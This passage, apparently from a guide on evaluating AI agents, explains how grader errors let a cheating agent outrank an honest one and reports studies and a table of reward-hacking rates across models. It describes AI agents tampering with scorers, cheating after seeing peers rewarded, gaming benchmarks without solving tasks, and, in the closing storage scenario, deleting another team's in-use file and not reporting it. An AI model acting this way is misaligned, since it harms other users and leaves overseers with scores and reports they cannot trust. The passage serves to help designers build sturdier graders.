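The grader from the first section wrongly rejects 10 percent of good work and wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad work. It gives an honest agent with a true success rate of 0.70 a score of 0.645. Now suppose another agent has a true rate of only 0.40, but in half of its failed attempts it finds a fault in the grader and exploits it. Its score is

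0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.675

so the weaker agent ranks first.

Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures cheating by 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes what counts, which includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

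| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they can't simply go into the formula for another benchmark. But they make it hard to assume that a grader has the same false-pass rate for every model.

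The instruction can also affect whether agents cheat. In the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A false pass that other agents can see may therefore lead to more false passes.

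In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues reported near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. They also fully patched WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds.

Designers need to test a grader against an agent that is trying to fool it, and repeat the test after every revision. They also need to base grades on evidence that the agent can't alter. A status field helps when an agent detects its own failure and reports it honestly, but an agent that optimizes only for the score can report success anyway. The recorded requests are stronger evidence if the agent can't edit the log.

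Even a grader that nobody can tamper with may have an incomplete criterion. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed this run. Weld and Etzioni imagined almost the same accident in 1994.
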